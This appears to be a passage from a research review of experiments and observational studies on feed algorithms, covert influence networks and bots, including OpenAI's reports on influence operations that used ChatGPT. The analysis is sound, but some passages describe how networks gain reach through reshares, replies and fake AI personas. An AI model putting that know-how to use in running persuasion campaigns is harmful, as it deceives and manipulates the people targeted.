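Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users accounts they didn't know, and some users follow them. If those users later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from these accounts. Someone who has spent years on the algorithmic feed already follows such accounts, so switching the algorithm off removes less than one might expect.

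The researchers have good evidence on what the algorithm promotes, because the extension recorded the first 100 posts that each volunteer would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share differed by only one point. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

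The evidence on following is thinner. The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants, of whom 556 had started on the chronological feed. Among those switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed. That is a difference of about ten people. Ten people can't have moved the average of a whole group by 0.12 SD, so the algorithm's own posts probably did most of the persuading during the seven weeks. (The count misses people who already followed such accounts and added more.)

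A second measure fits the theory better. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people would have gone back to a chronological feed in which the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following conservative accounts at the same rate as those who stayed, about 10% in each group.

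None of this tests whether following new accounts changed people's beliefs. Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same users, and they did not randomise who could follow new accounts. At least two other explanations fit the same data.

One possible explanation is that the first weeks of exposure matter most. If users learn most of what they will learn from the algorithmic feed in the first month and then remember it, switching the algorithm on has an effect and switching it off does not, even if they follow no new accounts.

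The other is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. "For you" was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to even out these differences did not change the results, but the researchers concede that it could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

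If follows matter, an AI account that gains followers through recommendation keeps much of its audience after the platform stops recommending it. A test that filters only recommended posts would miss much of its influence.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching tabs changes everything in the feed at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reranked only one kind of post. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the procedure in detail.

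A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants ordinarily saw.

The team recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and accepted only those with at least 5% political content in their feeds. Of 1,662 people who enrolled, 1,256 finished. For three days the extension only watched. For the next seven it altered the treatment groups' feeds in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

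- In the first (727 people), it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%.
- In the second (529 people), it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own side. The team took them from other participants' feeds, because it had no access to X's full stock. Exposure rose by 23%.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The team had chosen its sample size to detect a shift of about two points. Both intervals come close to zero, and studies that only just reach significance tend to overstate the true effect.

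The effects were somewhat larger in answers to questions that the extension placed inside the feed, and less hostile feeds also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not follow up with people after that, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first experiment removed around 15 of these and the second added around 4, yet the effects were about the same size. The point estimates imply that each added post had roughly four times the effect of each removed one, but the intervals are far too wide to establish that ratio. The added posts were also limited to ones that matched the user's politics. Even so, the two experiments provide the most direct comparison yet of adding and removing the same type of content.

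The preprint reported no significant effects on engagement. In the published version, according to The Decoder, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see, as users did in Meta's like-minded experiment. The team has since released the tool's code for other researchers, according to the University of Washington (2026).

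### Five algorithms for six months

Stray and colleagues used the extension method on three platforms and over a much longer period. They held a contest for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between the parties, and judges chose three winners. The team added two of its own, built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension either applied one of the five algorithms to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or left the feeds unchanged.

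| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 SD |
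| Diverse Approval | replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties to value | −0.011 SD |
| Add News | inserted posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044 SD |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, though this part of the result was not significant at the 5% level. Only the second and fifth algorithms had significant effects individually. Each estimate has a margin of about ±0.035 SD, which is too wide to establish that any one algorithm beat the others.

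The overall fall in polarization is also fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, but the team had registered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a value below 0.005. The fall in polarization would not meet that threshold, but the finding that participants had slightly worse self-reported experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD) would.

Attrition was severe. The team approached over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000, mostly on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, forming the official sample, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the study's preregistration, had allowed for as many as 12,000. The estimate compares people's later answers with their earlier ones, so it effectively depends on the roughly 5,000 people who completed at least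 one later survey.

People left the treatment and control groups at almost identical rates, which protects the comparison between them. But people who keep a research extension running for six months for $10 and a chance of winning $500 are probably unusual in other ways too.

Exposure was also small. The team required at least 30% of a person's social media use to be on a desktop computer, and the extension couldn't change feeds on other devices. It recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day across all three sites. Piccardi's participants, whom the researchers had told to use X daily in the browser, averaged 44 minutes on X alone. An effect of 0.03 SD from so little exposure is perhaps more impressive than it looks, but nobody knows whether it would grow in proportion if the change also reached people's phones.

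*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the project's blog, gives two more reasons to expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such an algorithm. Less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to succeed under the new ranking. Both are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test either.

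The results on time spent are mixed and may contain an error. In the headline figures, the five algorithms together cut active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, and raised it on X by 0.32. The paper gives almost the same numbers for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms alone. The five separate estimates for X average an increase of only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. So the headline increase for X probably covers only the two Jigsaw-based algorithms. The combined change across the three platforms, a fall of 0.19 minutes, was not significant at the 5% level.

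### Adding posts to a feed

Add News is the closest existing model for an experiment that inserts AI-authored posts. The team chose 95 outlets that the rating services NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both considered reliable. Software collected the outlets' recent posts, a quarter from left-leaning sources, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It then compared these posts with a sample of recent posts from each participant's feed and queued the closest matches, so a person who saw many posts about space launches would get news about space. The extension inserted queued posts into the main feed, up to 15% of what the person saw in a day, without removing any existing posts.

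Polarization fell by 0.044 SD, but people showed no measurable gain in news knowledge. They scored 0.089 SD lower than the control group on a quiz about recent headlines, a difference within the range of chance. They also rated their experience on the platforms 0.068 SD worse, the largest drop of the five.

Stray and colleagues inserted posts that already existed on the platform, with real authors, like counts and replies. A researcher could load the same queue with newly written AI-authored posts, but would need an account to publish them, or would have to use the extension to display posts that no other user could see or answer.

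Choosing a control group is the harder problem. Add News compared a feed containing extra news with an unaltered feed, so its result combines the effects of the posts' subject, their source and the number added. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, another group would have to see human-written posts on the same subjects, in the same numbers and positions.

### What other people seem to think, and what leaders post

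Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets anyone build a feed algorithm and offer it to users, so researchers there need neither an extension nor permission. In one Bluesky experiment, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) and described by Northwestern University (2026), a team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. The second was chronological. The third, which the team designed, gave less weight to the most extreme and prolific political users.

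After the election, the engagement feed contained 23% more moralised, emotional and partisan content than the chronological one. It made people worse at judging what others considered acceptable in political argument, by about 5 scale points. Users overestimated how much their peers disapproved of toxic posts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The engagement feed also raised perceived dislike between the parties after the election, but people's own positions on issues did not become detectably more extreme in eight weeks.

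Here people's perceptions of others' opinions changed but their own attitudes did not, so an experiment on AI-authored posts that asked people only about their own views would miss this kind of effect.

Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Elite Effect*, built a mobile app for reading X, so their experiment was not limited to desktop computers, but they neither altered nor recorded what people saw outside the app. The app hid posts by political leaders from one group, and posts by or mentioning them from another. Both groups saw less material from low-credibility sources and reshared much less of it. They were also less likely to believe misinformation and more accurate about facts.

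Meta's removal of untrustworthy sources, by contrast, had no measurable effect on belief in false claims. Leaders' posts probably make up much more of a political user's feed on X than the three or so posts a day that Meta removed. The app may also have reduced false beliefs by cutting out the leaders who repeat them, whatever the quality of the remaining news sources.

### Why the results differ from Meta's

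The studies disagree less when compared on the same outcomes. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. For affective polarization, Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD, almost the same as the 0.031 SD estimate from Meta's experiment on quitting Facebook. Stray and colleagues reported a reduction and the Meta team reported a null result mainly because the Meta team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested.

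The choice of outcome explains more. Gauthier's participants changed their views on investigations and a war that were in the news that summer, but not on which party they liked. Most adults formed their feelings about the parties long ago, whereas a few weeks of posts can still sway someone who has read little about a new indictment. Guess and colleagues asked about issues in 2020 and found no effect, but they only switched the algorithm off. No independent team has switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had been using the site without it.

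The X and Meta experiments differed in both platform and year, so the effects of platform and year are hard to separate. In both feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X, nearly half of the posts were political, and the algorithm favoured one side. Meta had its emergency measures in force for part of the 2020 experiments. Stray and colleagues have a little evidence that X itself matters. When they excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The estimate from the smaller sample is too imprecise to show that the two figures differ.

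The chronological feed changed many kinds of content at once, while Piccardi's extension removed only nine-tenths of one narrow, emotionally charged category. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain therefore overstates the conflict in reading Piccardi's result as a direct challenge to the chronological-feed study. Stray's team also thinks the choice of content explains the different results, since Meta's experiments changed the order or source of posts without regard to whether they were hostile or conciliatory.

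Removing posts also had an effect in Piccardi's first experiment, so the difference between adding and removing can't be the whole explanation, but it probably matters. Switching X's algorithm on changed views while switching it off did not, and inserting a few hostile posts a day had about the same effect as removing many more. An experiment that inserts AI-authored posts may therefore find effects that a filter removing the same posts would not, particularly on subjects participants have not made up their minds about.

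## Who sees covert networks, and whether their views change

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to see a government's ongoing propaganda campaign, so they study covert networks, which are coordinated groups of accounts that hide who runs them, after the fact. Once a platform has removed the accounts and shared a list of them, researchers look for those accounts in records of what people's feeds contained. Two such studies cover the 2016 and 2020 US elections. Both elections came before ChatGPT, so people probably wrote most of the posts, but AI-written campaigns have to reach users through the same feeds.

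### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation with close links to the Russian government, employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter and other platforms. Twitter later gave researchers the tweets from the accounts it had identified. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, searched for those tweets in the feeds of 1,496 American users who had agreed to share their Twitter usernames. YouGov had surveyed these users in April and October 2016 and again after the vote.

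The researchers had to infer exposure because Twitter had never told outsiders which users viewed which tweets. In 2016 a Twitter feed consisted mainly of tweets and retweets from accounts the user followed, so the team collected everything those accounts had posted and counted the Russian tweets. They call this count potential exposure. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that it is an upper limit. Someone who follows ten accounts and logs in every day will see all their tweets, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see very few.

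In the last month of the campaign, the average participant had about 4 Russian tweets a day in their potential feed, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, but the median number of Russian tweets was zero. Over the whole eight months, 1% of participants accounted for 70% of the potential exposure to Russian tweets, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to ordinary political content was much more evenly spread, with the top 1% accounting for 24% of exposure to news organisations and the top 1% for politicians accounting for 37%.

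If the eight-month concentration also held in the final month, the 15 most exposed people each had about 280 Russian tweets a day in their potential feeds. The next 135 had about 12 a day, and the other 1,346 had one every eleven days. These counts are upper limits, and nobody is likely to have read 280 tweets a day. They may overstate exposure most for the top 15, who matter most and probably followed a great many accounts. Tucker thinks the measure still separates people who saw plenty of these tweets from people who saw almost none, which seems right given the size of the gap.

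Most people did not follow the Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that participants followed. Most of the exposure was also among people who already agreed with the message. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and US investigators concluded that the campaign was meant to help Donald Trump.

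Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between participants' exposure and changes in their positions on issues, their polarization or their votes between surveys.

About 150 people had nearly all the exposure, which limits what the panel can rule out. A simple comparison of them with everyone else has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.17 SD, and adjusting for earlier survey answers might narrow it to about ±0.10 SD. For the 15 most exposed people, the margin is about ±0.5 SD. The panel is therefore good evidence against a large shift among exposed users, but it could easily miss a shift of 0.05 SD or a big change in a handful of people.

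Users were also not exposed at random. Strong Republicans were already very likely to vote for Trump, so finding no effect among them is little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted. The study covers only Twitter, not the same organisation's Facebook accounts or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Eady and colleagues warn in their institute's summary that the campaign may still have affected the election, or people's faith in it, in ways that a survey of individual attitudes does not detect.

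### What Meta's own records show for 2020

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's counts of actual views. On Facebook, a view means that the post was visible on screen for more than a quarter of a second. The paper belongs to the same project as the 2020 feed experiments. It covers 49 networks that Meta caught and removed, of which 13 had political aims and 36 used American politics to make money, mostly by drawing people to websites with advertising.

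Between June 2020 and February 2021, these networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, 15% of those active, and about 3 million on Instagram. Most of these people saw very few of the networks' posts. Facebook users who saw any saw 4.76 on average in nearly eight months. The top 1% of all active users accounted for 55% of the views, about 38 each, while the other 34 million viewers had about 2.3 each. On Instagram the top 1% accounted for 96% of views. The 70% concentration that Eady and colleagues inferred for Twitter falls between these two measured figures, so it probably wasn't an artefact of their method.

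Appel and colleagues also looked at survey participants who had seen network posts in the 41 days before the election. On average, such posts made up 0.3% of the political content these people viewed on Facebook. Even at the 99th percentile, the share was 3%.

Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached on the two platforms. The largest was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, which reached 13.4 million Facebook users through fake profiles of ordinary Americans. Another was a group in Kosovo that reached 10.5 million using a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each.

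Covert networks could reach far more people when ordinary users reshared their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts put its posts in front of 1.3 million people, and reshares by people outside the network put them in front of 13 million. Only 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw content from any of the networks reshared it, but each reshare showed a post to friends who had never heard of the account that wrote it, under the name of someone they knew. But on Instagram, where resharing works differently, one network reached 2.8 million people directly.

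The researchers couldn't tell why people reshared, or whether the networks had sought out users with many followers. Participants in the 2020 experiment whose feeds had reshares removed saw less network content. But they also used Facebook less overall, and too few of them had seen any network posts for the researchers to separate the effect of removing reshares from the effect of using Facebook less.

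AI makes it easier to write more posts and run more accounts. Judging by these figures, though, too few accounts didn't limit most networks' reach, since seven accounts in Kosovo reached more people than networks with hundreds. AI would help a network more if it produced posts that people want to share, or if its accounts reached strangers through replies. The 2020 data don't show whether replies do this, because they leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. The figures therefore understate reach, especially for commenting, the kind of activity that AI accounts are best at.

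The counts also depend on Meta, which decided which networks to include, had not kept all the data, and gave the researchers only a limited explanation of how it distinguishes a network's accounts from accounts that merely have ties to one. The counts omit any network that Meta never caught.

The 37 million figure measures only reach. The paper also includes one analysis of beliefs, based on 72,962 volunteers who had answered surveys. Only two networks, both run for profit, had enough viewers among the volunteers to study. People who had seen these networks' posts were worse at telling true statements from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. The researchers then reweighted the people who had not seen the posts to match the viewers on traits measured beforehand, such as age, ideology and trust in the media, and most of the differences disappeared. A further check showed that an unmeasured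 trait could easily explain the remaining differences. Appel and colleagues therefore say that the analysis is not evidence of an effect or of the absence of one.

### What concentration does to an average

Both studies fit a wider pattern. Untrustworthy sources had a similarly lopsided audience in the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a review of behavioural research, reports that exposure is low on average and heavy in a narrow fringe that seeks out such content. The review adds that the harms may be worse in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, but data from those countries are scarce.

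This pattern is reassuring about the average user, but it also makes harm to the most exposed users very hard to detect in ordinary studies. If the most exposed 1% of users shifted by 0.5 SD and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.005 SD. The 2020 experiments inside Facebook had margins of roughly ±0.03 SD, so they could not have detected a shift that small. To detect it, a study would have to deliberately recruit heavy viewers.

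The same problem limits studies of general social media use. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two panels of Americans, one around the 2020 election and one for six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Software recorded participants' time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, with usable records for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second. For each survey, the team picked true and false news stories that had just drawn heavy engagement on social media and asked participants to judge a claim from each.

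The researchers scored how well each person could tell the true claims from the false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the average was about 0.75. Heavier use was not associated with a significantly lower score on any of the four platforms. In a few cases people who said they used YouTube or Twitter more did slightly better, but the recorded data showed no such link. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (2019), by R. Kelly Garrett, the last author of the paper above, found that social media use had a small effect on false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012 but no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016.

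The 2026 study is fairly strong evidence that time on these platforms did not make Americans in general much worse at spotting false stories. It is weak evidence about covert networks, because it measured how long people spent on the platforms, not which posts they saw. If the typical viewer of a network saw two or three of its posts in eight months, they would usually have seen no more of them in an extra hour on Facebook.

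### People who argue with bots

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied people who had replied to a post, which is a stronger form of contact than viewing one. They collected about 200,000 tweets on Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement, from three weeks in late 2019. Their software classified nearly half of the accounts as bots.

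They then followed 303 human users who had replied to or commented on a bot's tweet, and 184 similar users who had not. For each person they compared the 30 days before the encounter with the 30 days after. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the exposed group's change, which cancels out anything affecting everyone at once, such as a news event.

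People's tweets became more negative in tone after they encountered a bot. The shift was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests, while opponents' tone did not change. People who encountered "astroturf" bots, which imitate a grassroots political movement, tweeted more afterwards, while those who encountered other kinds tweeted less. But exposed users' overall support for the protests did not change. About 7% of them switched sides, compared with 6% of unexposed users, and 9% moved towards neutrality, compared with 10%.

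So the encounters may have changed how people talked without changing what they wanted. The evidence that the bots caused even this change is weak. People choose whether to answer a bot, and those who do are probably already in an argument. The researchers matched users on measures such as follower counts and numbers of posts, which are poor measures of mood. Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups were following the same trend beforehand. The test of this assumption gave a p-value of 0.076 for tone, only slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting it.

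The measures have limits too. A program scored tone from the words in each tweet, so an activist who wrote angrily about the government would count as negative. ChatGPT rated each user's support for the protests from their tweets, and its ratings agreed well with human coders' ratings (a correlation of 0.88), but nobody asked the users. The researchers think the effects faded quickly.

### Who counts as a bot

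All of these results depend on somebody's decision about which accounts are fake or automated. There are three common ways to decide.

The first is to rely on the platform's takedowns. Platforms can see login records and other data that outsiders can't, so most accounts on their lists probably belong to a covert network. But the lists leave out whatever the platform missed, and Twitter added to its list of Russian accounts after first publishing it. Takedowns also identify deceptive accounts whether or not they are automated. According to Tucker, the Russian accounts in his study were run by people.

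Researchers without a list can use an account classifier, a program trained on known bots and known people. Botometer, the best-known one for Twitter, scores an account on over 1,000 features, including its profile, its contacts and the timing of its posts. Researchers then choose a cut-off above which an account counts as a bot. The climate study used 0.65, and also required at least one of the team's own models to agree. The team repeated its analysis with other cut-offs between 0.60 and 0.75 to check whether the result depended on the exact choice. This check can't reveal bots that score below all of these cut-offs, and those may be the ones that matter now. The team says that bots built on language models are almost impossible to tell from people, even for experts. Classifiers can also mistake real people for bots, because plenty of people schedule their posts with software.

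Text detectors analyze a post's words, not the account behind it. They can flag AI text that a person posts under his own name, which an account classifier would miss, but they can't flag a paid human troll. Many replies are also too short for them to work.

Each method counts some human posts as automated (false positives) and some automated posts as human (misses). An example shows how these errors affect an estimate. Suppose 10,000 residents of the city with the planned car charge use a platform. Of these, 1,000 have seen AI-authored posts attacking the charge, which lowered their support by 3 points out of 100. A detector finds 80% of the residents who saw these posts. It also wrongly counts 5% of the others as exposed, because they saw a human-written post that it misclassified as AI-authored.

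The detector therefore counts 800 + 450 = 1,250 residents as exposed, but only 64% of them had seen the posts. Of the 8,750 it counts as unexposed, 200 (2.3%) had seen them. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of 3 × (0.64 − 0.023) ≈ 1.9 points, which understates the effect by more than a third.

This problem gets worse as the posts become rarer. If only 100 residents had seen them, the same detector would flag 80 of those residents and 495 others. The gap would shrink to 0.4 points, even if the posts were just as persuasive, because most of the "exposed" group would never have seen one.

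The example so far assumes that the detector's errors are random. Suppose instead that it tends to mistake prolific human campaigners for bots. Those campaigners' readers are likely to oppose the charge already, say 5 points more than everyone else. Counting them as exposed to AI posts adds opposition to the exposed group that no AI post caused.

| Residents who really saw AI posts | Counted as exposed | Share of them really exposed | Estimated effect, random errors | Estimated effect, false positives already hostile |
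|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,250 | 64% | −1.9 points | −3.7 points |
| 100 of 10,000 | 575 | 14% | −0.4 points | −4.7 points |

The true effect is −3 points in every case. In the bottom right cell, more than 90% of the apparent effect comes from people who never saw an AI-authored post.

Surveying people before and after exposure helps, because a constant 5-point difference between groups cancels out when researchers compare changes. It doesn't help if the hostile group was already growing more hostile. Random assignment deals with that problem, but detection errors still cause some bias. If a platform withholds everything a detector flags, it also withholds the campaigners' posts that were flagged by mistake, and researchers then attribute the influence of those posts to AI.

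### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI can identify some AI-authored posts much more reliably than any of these methods can. It has records of what its models wrote, so its investigators can search social media for the same text. An exact match is unlikely to be a false positive. But OpenAI sees only what people produce with its own models, so it misses posts written with other models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The investigators found posts that matched the description, but almost nobody had looked at them. The most popular image they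 found on one site had 108 views.

The same report includes an accidental comparison between large and small accounts. A user connected to Rybar, a large pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven short posts from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. One post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI authorship.

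Follower counts explain most of the difference, but not all of it, since the large account got about 0.25 views per follower and the small one about 0.07. Because AI wrote all six posts, the comparison can't show whether human-written posts would have done better or worse on the same accounts.

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, published in 2020 by Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations and a co-author of the 2020 Meta study. *The Breakout Scale* describes a measure meant for investigators to use as soon as they find a campaign, relying only on what anyone can observe. Investigators usually don't know what the operators hoped to achieve and can't survey the readers, but they can see where the content travelled. The scale therefore has six categories, based on how far a campaign spreads beyond the place where it started.

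| Category | Requirement | Operations OpenAI placed there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese campaign on tariffs and technology (June) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Content linked to Rybar (February, top end); Russian campaign around a supposed research institute (August, lower end) |
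| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the content | Campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina (February, low end); Russian campaign in Africa (February, low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Russian campaign in Latin America (October) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

The June rating comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which found little or no engagement with most of the posts. The August rating comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Typical posts in that campaign had few views, though its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The October operation appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian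 ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

A campaign can reach a higher category with a smaller audience. The Argentine campaign's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions, but it reached Category 4 because some regional news sites ran its articles. The Rybar material stayed in Category 3, although the network's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers and one post had 150,000 views. The scale ranks a small story in a local newspaper above a widely viewed post, on the theory that a newspaper gives a story access to new readers and some credibility.

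A higher category also does not mean that AI did more of the work. The operators in the October operation mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI as saying that in most cases it did not see them create campaign material with its models. The operation ran a supposed research centre, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material was original work by local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. Internal reports are also poor evidence of success, because people have a reason to exaggerate to a superior.

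Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without having to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. The scale does not measure persuasion, so a campaign could reach Category 5 because a politician repeated a claim that nobody believed. A campaign that convinced a few hundred people in a single forum would stay in Category 1.

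Some researchers worry more about the second case than the first. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that want to go viral but misses those that build relationships or settle into a community. The paper cites Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which reached the same conclusion in 2025 after finding a commercial service that used Claude to run fake personas. Coordinated AI personas that changed what a group seems to believe would also score low as long as they stayed inside the group.

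OpenAI has mixed incentives when it rates the misuse of its own product, because low ratings make ChatGPT look less harmful, while dramatic cases make its investigators look effective. The June report dealt with campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, so the company was rating attacks on its own interests. Outsiders can check the public part of a rating, such as whether a newspaper ran an article, but not which posts came from ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has the records.

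Six ratings are also too few to predict what the next campaign will do. In the 2020 data, three of the 49 networks accounted for most of the reach. If campaigns that use AI vary as much, a random sample of six would include none of the big ones about two-thirds of the time.

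## Field experiments with researchers' own bots and planted comments

Researchers can choose who encounters accounts they run themselves, which they can't do with a government's covert accounts. Several teams have tested their own bots, awards and comments on people during their ordinary use of Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. Only two of the six main experiments used a language model to write what users read, and one of those models was GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The other four still provide a baseline for how much people respond to automated accounts and to strangers' comments.

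### Bots that spread a message

In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested whether it matters if a user sees a message repeatedly from one account or from several. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that looked human at a glance. Each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts a day that seemed likely to follow back, and unfollowed those that didn't. When a user followed one bot, the others tried to attract the same user, so many people ended up following several. The bots had about 25,000 followers in total when they began promoting eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and one about a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The researchers measured whether users retweeted the messages.

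The team fitted two models to the retweets. In simple contagion, every tweet a user sees has the same chance of producing a retweet, whoever sent it. If q is the chance that the user sees a given tweet, ρ is the chance that a tweet they see leads to a retweet, and N is the number of tweets sent, then:

P(retweet) = 1 − (1 − qρ)^N

In simple contagion, if q is 20% and ρ is 1%, ten tweets give a 2% chance of a retweet, whether they come from one bot or five. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts the user has seen the message from, and rises steeply near a threshold.

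Complex contagion fitted the data better for every value of q the team tried, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, though the gap was small when q was below 0.1. A network of AI accounts that repeat each other might therefore spread a message further than one account that posts just as often.

The evidence for this is weaker than you'd expect from an experiment. The team knew what the bots had sent but not what users had seen, so it had to assume values for q. It also didn't randomly assign people to follow one bot or several. People who follow back every account may also retweet more freely, which alone could make several sources look more effective than one.

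### Paying people to follow the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, used random assignment and measured opinions as well as activity. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered randomly chosen members of each party $11 to follow a bot for a month, without telling them what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the bot's tweets, including one in which they had to identify an animal whose picture the bot had posted twice a day and then deleted.

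By the end of the month, Republicans who were offered the liberal bot were 0.12 points (about 0.11 SD) more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views than Republicans in the control group. The interval implied by the reported test statistic is roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is well within the range of chance.

These are intention-to-treat effects, and only 57% of the Republicans accepted the offer. Bail and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.19 points among those who followed the bot, and 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. The 0.19 estimate is safer, because the 0.60 figure is close to the result of attributing the whole group's shift to those 53 people. That attribution is valid only if the bot had no effect on the other 128 who followed it.

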